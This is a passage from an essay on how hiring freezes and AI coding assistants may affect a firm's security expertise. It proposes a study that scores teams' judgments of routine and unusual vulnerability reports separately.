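Hiring juniors does not solve this immediately. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it, though Kraishan notes that another such study found partly conflicting results. A junior can usefully judge unusual findings only after learning which parts of the system trust which others. A hiring freeze takes years to reduce the number of senior engineers, so a firm's security record today is weak evidence of how a freeze it began last year will affect its security.

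Nobody seems to have published the data that would settle this question. Many firms already record when they learn of a vulnerability and when they repair it. They would also need to record when someone correctly diagnosed it, whether the repair held, and how long the people who worked on it had worked on that system. Researchers could then see whether teams with few people in their second to fifth year take longer, and whether the delay is in diagnosis or repair. Stenberg's experience suggests it would be in diagnosis.

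Those records alone would not be enough, because firms may give their oldest systems and hardest findings to their most senior teams. Researchers could also have each team judge, with AI help, 40 reports about a copy of its own system. Half the reports would describe real flaws and half would be false. In each half, some reports would concern well-known flaws and the rest would depend on the firm's own rules.

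The researchers should score routine and unusual reports separately. Suppose two teams each judge 18 of 20 routine reports correctly, but one gets 16 of 20 unusual reports right and the other gets nine. The second team is as good as the first on routine flaws and no better than chance on the rest, but the totals alone, 34 and 27 out of 40, would not show this. The second team's firm could safely leave the routine reports to a small staff with AI, and should spend its training money on teaching people how its own systems fit together.
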